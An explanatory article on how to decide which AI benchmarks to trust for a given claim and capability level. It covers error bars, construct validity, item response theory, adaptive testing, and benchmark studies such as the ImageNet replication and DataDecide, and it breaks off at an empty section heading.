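# Choosing which AI benchmarks and evaluations to trust at a given level of capability

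## What a benchmark score is and what trusting it means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, or longer jobs that a system carries out with tools such as a web browser. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, a term for any structured test of an AI system, including probing by experts and trials with human participants. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers read them when they choose one. Regulators have started to use benchmarks too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Benchmarks have also influenced research. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat rival algorithms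 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to that result.

However, problems that separated the best systems one year can fail to separate the best systems the next, and a test hard enough for the newest systems may give every small system a score near zero. Evaluators therefore have to decide which tests to trust for which systems, and to do that they first need to know what goes into a score.

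### From one question to a published number

In testing, a single question, such as a multiple-choice science question, is called an item. The evaluator puts the item in a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and a program called a harness sends the prompt to the model. The harness also sets everything else about the run: the tools the model may use, the limit on how much text it may produce, the computing environment and the scoring.

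Evaluators vary in these choices more than a leaderboard shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, asks models to reason step by step without showing them worked examples. It leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions usually given before a conversation) empty and keeps each model's default temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Another evaluator may choose differently on every point and still report the result under the same benchmark's name. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, such differences, along with differences in how evaluators access the model, make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare.

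The model's answer then goes to a grader, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines as logic that scores some aspect of performance. A grader can compare letters for a multiple-choice item or run tests that a program must pass. Each attempt at a task is called a trial, and Anthropic runs several trials per task because a model's output varies between attempts. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every tool call and intermediate result. Epoch AI keeps the prompt, response and score for every question, so a reader who doubts one of its averages can check the individual results.

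The average itself is simple. A right answer counts 1, a wrong answer counts 0, and the mean of these is the published percentage. The error bar takes a little more thought. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions, and asks how far the average on this draw might sit from the average on the whole pool. For items that are simply right or wrong, with a share *p* right out of *n* independent items, the standard error is

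SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A system that gets 140 of 200 items right scores 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the interval stretches from about 64% to 76%. The same 70% on 5,000 items would carry an interval of little more than a point each way.

This formula assumes that the items are independent, and often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Repeated trials can reduce the variance only so far. In Miller's worked case, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, answering each item twice removes a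 third of the variance, but no number of repeats removes more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual method of estimating a score's uncertainty, which relies on the central limit theorem, works for benchmarks with thousands of items but understates the uncertainty for those with fewer than a few hundred. The US standards institute NIST fitted a single statistical model to all the answers from 22 language models on 3 benchmarks. This quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and also estimated how hard each item is.

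Error bars can change which model looks better. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems translated into several languages. Dreadnought therefore wins on two of the three benchmarks, but when Miller compares the models question by question, only Galleon's lead is statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for that lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

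### Repeatable and still wrong

Reliability is how closely a score repeats when the same system retakes the test under the same conditions. A language model's score can vary between such runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists random sampling of the output, differences in hardware behaviour, chance events in the test environment and the evaluation procedure itself as sources of variation. Validity, a separate property, is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the score.

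A test can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. In an invented example, a company writes 500 multiple-choice arithmetic problems to measure how well AI systems reason about quantities. The wrong options tend to be round numbers, while the right answers are seldom round. A system that does little more than avoid round numbers scores 88.0%, 87.6% and 88.4% on three consecutive days, with a confidence interval of about three points each way, so the test is reliable. But when the company removes the options and asks for the number itself, the system gets only 31% right. Running the original test a hundred more times would have narrowed the interval, but the score would still have had little to do with arithmetic.

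Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the committee's newest idea, construct validity, for cases where no single outcome can serve as the true answer. A construct is the ability or quality that a test's makers want to measure, as distinct from the score. In their illustration, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That is enough to predict sweaty palms, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, such as correlations with other people's ratings of the student's tenseness and with an established anxiety scale. The investigator also needs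 to check that the scores don't correlate with social class and career aims, because if they did, the test might be measuring academic ambition instead.

"Mathematical reasoning" and "software engineering skill" are constructs in just this sense.

The committee had listed four types of validity. In 1989 Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, recast validity as a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. He restated this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He also named the ways tests go wrong. The round-number problem is a case of what he called construct-irrelevant easiness, where clues in the format let someone answer correctly without the ability being tested. Construct-irrelevant difficulty is the reverse, as when students who know the history fail a history test because they read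 poorly. Anthropic reports a similar case in AI, where a model failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. A test can also be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct.

Evidence for validity comes in several kinds, whose names the AI literature has borrowed from psychology. Content evidence shows that a test covers the whole of the ability it claims to measure. A benchmark of how well AI agents use tools should sample the whole range of tool use, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the possibility that such a benchmark covers only the part that a program can easily score, such as whether a call to another piece of software succeeded. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same ability. If two teams independently build tests of bug-fixing, both should rank systems in roughly the same order. Discriminant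 evidence is the absence of a strong link with abilities the test isn't meant to measure. If scores on maths word problems correlate more strongly with reading-comprehension scores than with other maths scores, the maths test is partly a reading test. Predictive evidence connects the score to a later result outside the test, for instance when systems with higher coding scores go on to write more patches that software maintainers accept.

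Messick asked for a convincing argument from the available evidence and did not require every kind of evidence for every test. He also wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or undermine it.

### Why trust belongs to a use

Cronbach and Meehl wrote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately. We can reasonably infer that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the olympiad problems require similar techniques. The same score doesn't adequately support the inference that the system reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and the ability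 to monitor one's own thinking. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists treat validity as a property of the test itself. For choosing between benchmarks, it is more practical to judge validity by how a score is used, since a flawed test can still support a modest claim. The use also determines what kind of accuracy matters, since a test may rank systems correctly even when its percentages are poor measures of their level of skill.

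The inference depends on the systems tested as well as on the claim. A capability regime is the range of systems and tasks for which evaluators use a test, defined by the systems' level of ability, the kind and length of the tasks, and the tools allowed. Suppose a school-level maths benchmark has 1,000 independent items. Two small models score 41% and 58%, a gap of 17 points, which is far more than the standard error of about 2 points on the difference. Two much stronger models score 98.6% and 98.9%, a difference of three questions, which is well within the noise. The benchmark is useful for choosing between the small models but can't separate the stronger ones. Evaluators call this loss of separating power at the top of the scale saturation.

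Designing around this limit involves a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* describes for someone with 1,000 questions to write. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level but can't detect them elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range of ability, but only a few questions bear on any one level, so the results are noisy everywhere. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together, quantifies this trade-off.

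The sources of error also change as models become more capable. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds, the software that lets a model act in steps and use tools, greatly affect scores on tests of AI agents, especially for weaker models. Bugs and instability in the services evaluators use to access models particularly affect newer models. So a test setup that measures one generation of models accurately may distort the scores of another, even if the test items stay the same.

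### How often benchmark builders make the case

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) examined how often people who build benchmarks argue for their validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, with coverage up to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522, and human reviewers cut them to 445. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted by hand, the automatic screen caught 89% of the relevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers using a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

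Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors say it measures. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared their results with another benchmark of a similar ability, and about a third with human performance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The 53.4% counts every paper that addressed the question at all, including some that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The count is also unreliable, and the data support no reading more precise than "about half". Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on this question only 53.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.305 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined what it was measuring, their agreement was barely better than a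 coin toss. The 16.0% rests on a more factual question, although Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for it. They also concede that the review misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Their eight recommendations start with defining the ability being tested and measuring only that ability. A strict answer format or complicated instructions can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability, and complicated instructions hurt weaker models most. The third recommendation is to use a representative sample of tasks. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and AIME scores would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Builders should also disclose the limits of any dataset they reuse, and hold some test items back in case others turn up in a model's training data (contamination).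 The remaining recommendations are to compare models with proper statistics, study the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of its target.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. Its creators did well to write the problems from scratch, have people check them, and report results over multiple runs, but they published no analysis of errors. Models also score markedly lower on new questions of the same type, which suggests that contamination has inflated the scores. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but that claiming it measures "logical reasoning" requires a clearer argument.

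## State the claim the score must support

A score can support one claim and not another, so choosing a benchmark starts with writing down the claim before looking at any scores. The written version should include the decision that depends on the claim, the systems and tasks it covers, and the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting it.

Official guidance has started to ask for much of this. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide from nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they build or run anything. They should then define the ability precisely, list what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately. For each benchmark they consider, they should record whether it measures the ability directly, measures something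 related, or predicts a later outcome. The guide formally excludes tests of AI agents but says its practices apply to many of them.

A US draft from January 2026 also begins with objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces that draft, says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims. Public comments on the August draft closed on October 6, so its wording may still change.

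The claim should include how much each kind of error matters, because that affects what to measure. The international guide gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applications. If the company is mostly worried about missing strong candidates, it should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the system picks. If it is mostly worried about wasting interviews on weak candidates, it should look at precision, the share of the system's picks who are strong. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and an overall accuracy figure would not show the difference.

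### Order, level and construct

Suppose one coding agent solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 72%. A reader might conclude that the first agent is better (a claim about order), that it will solve about 80% of such tasks (a claim about level), or that it can do software engineering (a claim about a construct). One of these claims can be false while another is true, as researchers found when they rebuilt the ImageNet test.

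By 2019 developers had spent almost ten years competing on the same ImageNet images, and many suspected they had fitted their models to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making a new test with the original method. They collected photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals. They then paid crowd workers to pick out the images that showed each kind of object, using instructions close to the original ones. The new test had 10,000 images.

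Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 points lower. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models, however, hardly changed. The model in 21st place stayed 21st, and AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, stayed 64th. The old leader slipped to third and the model in fourth place rose to first, but both scored 72.2%, so that swap means little. A straight line described the relationship well:

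new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

On this line, a model with 80% on the old test gets 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% gets 57.5%. The gap between them grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1.

That slope counts against the suspicion that developers had overfitted. If they had, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues admit that they can't exclude a kind of overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount. But they found a better explanation in the choice of images. They made three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs, removing wrong labels by hand. The versions differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. On the version with the most frequently picked images,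 average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original test, and on the version closest to the original procedure it was 11.8 points below. Average accuracy thus differed by about 14 points between the two versions, although the models were the same and the labels were correct. Anyone who claims that a system "does 80% of such tasks" therefore has to specify the tasks quite precisely.

To show how the order could survive, Recht and colleagues give a simple model. Each system has a skill *s*. The difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Expected accuracy is then

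accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Harder images raise *μ* and lower everyone's accuracy, but the system with the larger *s* stays ahead whatever *μ* and *σ* are. Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration. It also suggests when the order might break, because it gives each system a single skill that applies equally to both tests. If one developer has trained heavily on tasks in the old test's format and its rival hasn't, the first developer's system has more skill on the old test than on the new one, and the two systems may change places.

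Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* explains that the ImageNet result has limited bearing on other benchmarks because it concerns a fresh, harder draw of the same task. It doesn't cover contamination, saturation, or developers training for a test to different degrees, all of which are current problems with language models. So a claim about order still needs its own evidence, though often less than a claim about level.

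### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, uses the ImageNet result to explain why people who argue about benchmarks so often talk past each other. A developer checking whether the latest change helped can use a benchmark as a compass, which only has to rank systems correctly. A regulator or customer deciding whether a system is ready needs a certificate, so the score itself has to indicate how well the system performs outside the test. Koyejo objects that people take scores produced for the first purpose and use them for the second without further evidence.

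The consequences of a mistake also differ. A development team that misreads a benchmark may waste a training cycle, but it bears most of the loss itself. When a system passes a test it should have failed, the harm usually reaches users who had no part in the testing. A company can limit that harm by running a pilot first. Regulators often can't, and the companies they regulate have a reason to optimise for whatever score the rule mentions. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless gives benchmarks a part in such decisions, including the classification of models by systemic risk. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues also expect benchmarks to inform the Act's requirements on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems.

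Practitioners seem to make a similar distinction. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which Koyejo co-wrote, reports interviews with 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For the academics, a higher score was often enough, and one research team lead said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. For people in product and policy, a low score could stop a model's release, but a high score wasn't enough to secure it. One product researcher said that he gets "very nervous" when colleagues call a model launchable because of a benchmark.

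The interviews also show when a benchmark is enough. A speech recognition developer was content with public tests because they measure the share of words a system gets wrong, which is close to what he cared about. A medical AI researcher, however, found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't carry over to the clinic. A senior engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health. If he is right, scores are safer for comparing two versions of one model than models from different companies, which fits Koyejo's warning about unequal training.

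A sample of nineteen people is too small to show how common any of these views is. Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and nearly all the participants were men. Their experiences also differed. A research engineer described a very bad score as a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a software developer had never seen anyone launch or cancel anything critical because of a benchmark. The interviews took place in September 2024, so they provide little evidence about the coding agents that companies use now.

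Treating a score meant to guide development as evidence that a system is reliable does the most harm when systems are strong. When every candidate fails most of the tasks, few people would let one work unsupervised, and the scores mainly help developers decide what to improve. When a system scores 90%, people start to see the score as permission to rely on it.

### From the claim to the evidence it needs

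Salaudeen and colleagues give a procedure for choosing evidence. The evaluator first identifies the object of the claim, or what the claim is about. The object can be a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook, or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then states the claim and asks whether the available score measures that object. If it doesn't, the evaluator needs evidence that the score predicts the object, or an argument that connects the two through some underlying ability.

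One of their examples uses GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Suppose a hospital infers from a system's high GPQA score that the system will diagnose patients accurately. The object of this claim is diagnostic accuracy, which is a criterion because doctors can compare the system's answers with confirmed diagnoses. But GPQA measures how well the system answers multiple-choice science questions.

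The most direct remedy would be to give several systems both GPQA and a set of real cases, and see whether their GPQA scores predict how well they diagnose. The paper that introduced GPQA contains no such evidence. The hospital could instead argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produces good diagnoses, but each step needs support. GPQA might mostly reward specialised knowledge and memory, and there is usually no accepted account of how one kind of reasoning relates to another in AI systems. The hospital shouldn't make the claim on this evidence.

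The score can still support a narrower claim, that the system accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. The score measures this ability directly, so the evaluator only has to check that the questions cover the subjects well and that the result holds in the setting the claim is about.

A team should write its claim about a criterion whenever it can. Salaudeen and colleagues, following the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, hold that a score that reliably predicts a useful outcome may be valid for that use even if theorists dispute what ability it reflects. For example, a company that wants its bugs fixed doesn't have to settle what software engineering ability is.

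The procedure doesn't say how much evidence is enough, because that depends on the decision. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend fixing the acceptable risk in advance and demanding more evidence for claims that could do more harm. Evidence that is good enough for a puzzle game may be too weak for medical triage. They also ask decision-makers to record their reasons, any gaps in the evidence, and a date for review. Two careful groups could still disagree, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective.

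### Compare the items with what the user means

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents, so the evaluator should also look at the items. The popular benchmarks together contain tens of thousands of items, and finding the relevant ones by hand takes a long time. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding them. The evaluator describes a use in ordinary words, such as "creating Matplotlib visualizations". A language model writes three sample test questions for that use, in different formats, and the tool searches for the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. A language model then removes items that are clearly off topic.

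To check the results, Diddee and colleagues asked ten practitioners in language processing to judge the tool's top 20 items for each of 71 uses. Three people judged each item, making 4,260 judgements. A relevant item scored 1 and a partly relevant one 0.5. The average was 0.70 for new uses that practitioners had suggested and 0.96 for academic subjects. The 0.96 overstates how well the tool works, because for academic subjects the practitioners checked only the ten uses that an automatic judge had rated best. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners' average was 0.58, while the automatic judge's was 0.88. Agreement among the practitioners was low, with a kappa between 0.10 and 0.29, although they mostly disagreed about whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant. The tool is good enough to find items worth reading, but not to decide which items count.

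When the request was to write a function in Python, the automatic judge rated 87% of the retrieved programming test items relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. No people checked these particular figures, but a plain keyword search showed the same pattern. A high score for "code generation" may therefore be weak evidence of how well a coding agent will handle a team's Go code.

Diddee and colleagues also compared how eight models ranked on a dedicated benchmark and on the items the tool retrieved for the same use. The rankings roughly agreed for some uses and reversed for others. On questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead. Models had kept their order on the new ImageNet test, which used the same task and scoring as the original. Here the format and scoring changed, and the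 order sometimes changed too, even though the subject was the same. An evaluator who reads a sample of items should therefore note what the system has to produce and how the test scores it, as well as the topic.

### A written claim for choosing a coding agent

A hypothetical company that maintains payment software wants to buy a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run programs to finish a programming task. Its development team writes down the following.

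By the end of November, the team must choose one of three coding agents for a one-year contract, or choose none. Two run on frontier models, and the third on a small open-weight model the team could host itself. The tasks are bug reports and small feature requests in the team's Go and TypeScript repositories that would each take one of its developers between half an hour and four hours. Each agent gets the repository, a terminal and the test suite, has no access to live payment systems, and may spend up to $5 per task. The claim is that the chosen agent will resolve at least 60% of these tasks, and more than either of the other candidates would. A task counts as resolved when a reviewer merges the agent's patch after at most 15 minutes of corrections. The claim does not cover system design, security-critical code or software engineering in general. If the team buys an agent that falls short,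 reviewers will lose hours on bad patches, and a fault they miss could charge customers the wrong amount. If the team rejects an agent that would have been good enough, its developers will keep fixing small bugs by hand until the next review in six months. The team considers a bad purchase the worse mistake, so it will not buy if the evidence is unclear.

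## Find the range of ability the test can measure

A benchmark whose tasks match a written claim can still be too easy or too hard for the systems under comparison. An evaluator can check this by using item response theory to calculate how precisely the benchmark measures systems at any given level of ability.

### Why precision depends on the system

A widely used version of the theory, the two-parameter model, gives each system a single number for its ability, θ. Each item gets two numbers, a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the system gets the item right is

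P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If *a* is close to zero, strong systems are hardly more likely than weak ones to get the item right, so the item is of little use for comparing them.

Evaluators estimate these numbers in a step called calibration. They collect many systems' right and wrong answers and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit those answers. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so evaluators often set the average ability of the calibration systems to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A system at θ = 3 is then three standard deviations above that average.

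How much one answer reveals about θ depends on how quickly P changes with ability and on how much the answer varies by chance. The slope of P is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). The item's information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Information peaks where P is one half and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. It adds up across items, provided that the answers of a system of given ability are independent of one another. The standard error of the estimated ability is then

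SE = 1 / √(sum of the items' information)

Suppose a test has 100 items, all with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0. For a system with ability θ = 0, each item provides 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625 units of information, so the total is 56.25 and the standard error is 0.13. A system at θ = 3 gets 98.9% of the items right, so each item provides only 0.024 units and the standard error is 0.64. Measuring this system as precisely as the first would take about 2,300 such items, but 100 items with b = 3 and the same discrimination would be enough.

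A score close to 100% can have a very narrow error bar even when the system's ability is quite uncertain. The second system's score has a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 5 for the first, but its ability is less certain because scores barely change with ability near θ = 3. A gain of 0.1 in ability adds less than a fifth of a point there, compared with almost 4 points near θ = 0.

### Reading off the measurement range

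To find a test's measurement range, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable standard error and finds the abilities at which the test's standard error does not exceed it. The table compares the test above with another test of 100 items, whose discriminations are also 1.5 but whose difficulties are spaced evenly from −3 to 3.

| System's ability | Expected score, all items at b = 0 | SE, all items at b = 0 | SE, items spread from −3 to 3 |
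|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.28 |

If the limit is 0.3, the first test has a range of about −1.9 to 1.9, which corresponds to scores between 5% and 95%. The second test covers slightly more than −3 to 3, but it is less precise in the middle.

The limit should depend on how small a difference matters for the decision. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, calculate the confidence that one system is better than another as

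confidence = Φ( (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Imagine that the payment company's two agents built on frontier models have abilities of 2.0 and 2.6, and that the small open-weight model is at −1. If the estimates come out at the true values, the first test gives only about 85% confidence that the better frontier agent really is better. The spread-out test gives 96%. A test with all 100 items at a difficulty of 2 gives 99.9%, but the small model would score about 1% on it. The company may therefore need a hard test to choose between the frontier agents and a broader one to see how far behind the small model is.

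Many published benchmarks don't include fitted item difficulties. An evaluator with only item-level results can still count the items that some systems of the relevant strength pass and others fail. If there are very few, the test can't separate those systems well, however many items it has in total.

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem at the low end, because a system that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a three-parameter model, which adds a lower limit *c* to the probability of a right answer:

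P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, *c* might be about 0.25. Adding this to the test with all items at b = 0 raises the standard error from 0.64 to 0.74 at θ = 3. At θ = −3, the standard error rises from 0.64 to about 3.6, because nearly all of such a weak system's right answers are lucky guesses. A multiple-choice test therefore stops being informative sooner for weak systems than for strong ones. The extra parameter doesn't always help in practice. When Li and colleagues compared the two models on five benchmarks, the three-parameter version was clearly better on TruthfulQA, but results on the other four were mixed.

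### Choosing different items for different systems

Since an item is most informative about systems whose ability is near its difficulty, an evaluator can give each system different items. Computerised exams in education already do this. The program starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the system's ability from the answer, and then picks the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. It repeats this until it has used a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

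Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested this method on models still in training (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025). They took six open language models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and used 61 to 94 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each model's training run. The six benchmarks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. They estimated the difficulties and discriminations from the results of 102 other models, leaving out close relatives of the six.

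The Fluid Benchmarking paper compared three methods. The first takes a random sample of items and reports plain accuracy. The second also takes a random sample but reports the model's estimated ability. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, also reports estimated ability but chooses the items adaptively.

They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability, as with MMLU and the science test ARC Challenge. With 100 items, the two ranks differed by an average of 16.9 for plain accuracy, 10.6 for ability estimated from random items, and 8.7 for the adaptive method. They also measured how much the scores varied from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall change in training, and got 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for ability estimated from random items, and 6.1 for the adaptive method. So most of the gain in agreement came from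 estimating ability, while most of the gain in steadiness came from choosing suitable items. The advantage in agreement was largest for short tests and had shrunk to less than one rank by 500 items.

The most useful items changed a great deal during training. When Hofmann and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, the program selected very easy items for the early checkpoints and gradually moved to hard ones. A version that stopped once the estimate was precise enough needed about 20 items at the start of the run and more than 80 midway. Another model's accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed about the same for the last 30% of training, which could have suggested that the model had stopped improving, but its estimated ability kept rising to the end.

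These results support using adaptive testing to track a model through training. They provide less evidence about whether the scores are valid for other uses, because the check compares one benchmark with another similar one. The six models also included no frontier agents.

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to more than 3,000 models that had finished training. On HellaSwag, their program used an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600, and its ability estimates had a mean error of 0.157 compared with using the whole bank. Two of the models scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 because the first had solved more of the hard items. They also report that between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but ten places is a small move among 3,000 models. Their better evidence comes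 from splitting each benchmark in half at random and ranking the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the two rankings correlated at 0.981 when based on ability and 0.943 when based on accuracy, although on HellaSwag the difference was only 0.002.

The savings also depend on someone having calibrated the items by estimating their difficulty. Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. Their program stops testing a pair of models once there is enough evidence of which is better. It needed only 2% of the items, and its rankings agreed with the full results noticeably better than rankings from random items at the same cost. But the calibration recovers its cost only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A public leaderboard could reach that number, while a company comparing three agents would lose money unless someone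 else had already published the item difficulties.

### Small models and early training runs

Model developers often have to compare models that score near the bottom of a benchmark's range. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train a small model on each one and use the dataset that gives the best results to train the large model. This only works if the benchmark can distinguish between the small models and if large models trained on the same datasets would rank in the same order.

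In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that scored better with small models also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. They call the share of pairs where it did decision accuracy, and guessing would get 50%. Averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, decision accuracy was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters, which leaves about 60 wrong choices among the 300 possible pairs. Some of these must be close calls, since even at the largest size, the standard deviation of scores between random starting points for the same collection could be as high as 2 percentage points.

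How well small models predicted the results of larger ones depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave good predictions from models that used a tiny fraction of the larger models' computing power. HellaSwag needed much more. Predictions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were hardly better than chance until the models were as large as the ones they were meant to predict. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none gave better decisions than ranking the models at one small size with the same amount of computing power.

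Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to identify the good benchmarks in advance. Their signal is the difference between the best and worst model's scores, divided by the average score, for models trained with similar amounts of computing power. Their noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average. A benchmark is useful when the first is large relative to the second:

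signal-to-noise ratio = relative spread between models / relative variation between checkpoints

HellaSwag scores were steady from one checkpoint to the next, but the models scored so close together that their order was still uncertain. ARC Challenge scores differed more between models but were also much noisier. The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. Both studies come from the Allen Institute for AI, and the second reuses the first's models, so it does not independently confirm the first. An evaluator has to recalculate the ratio for each size of model, because a benchmark that is mostly noise for small models may work well for larger ones.

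The ratio can also help shorten a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full benchmark. But the subjects that are kept may no longer represent the ability the benchmark was meant to cover, so Li and colleagues warn that anyone shortening a test needs to balance its content deliberately.

### Progress that pass/fail scores hide

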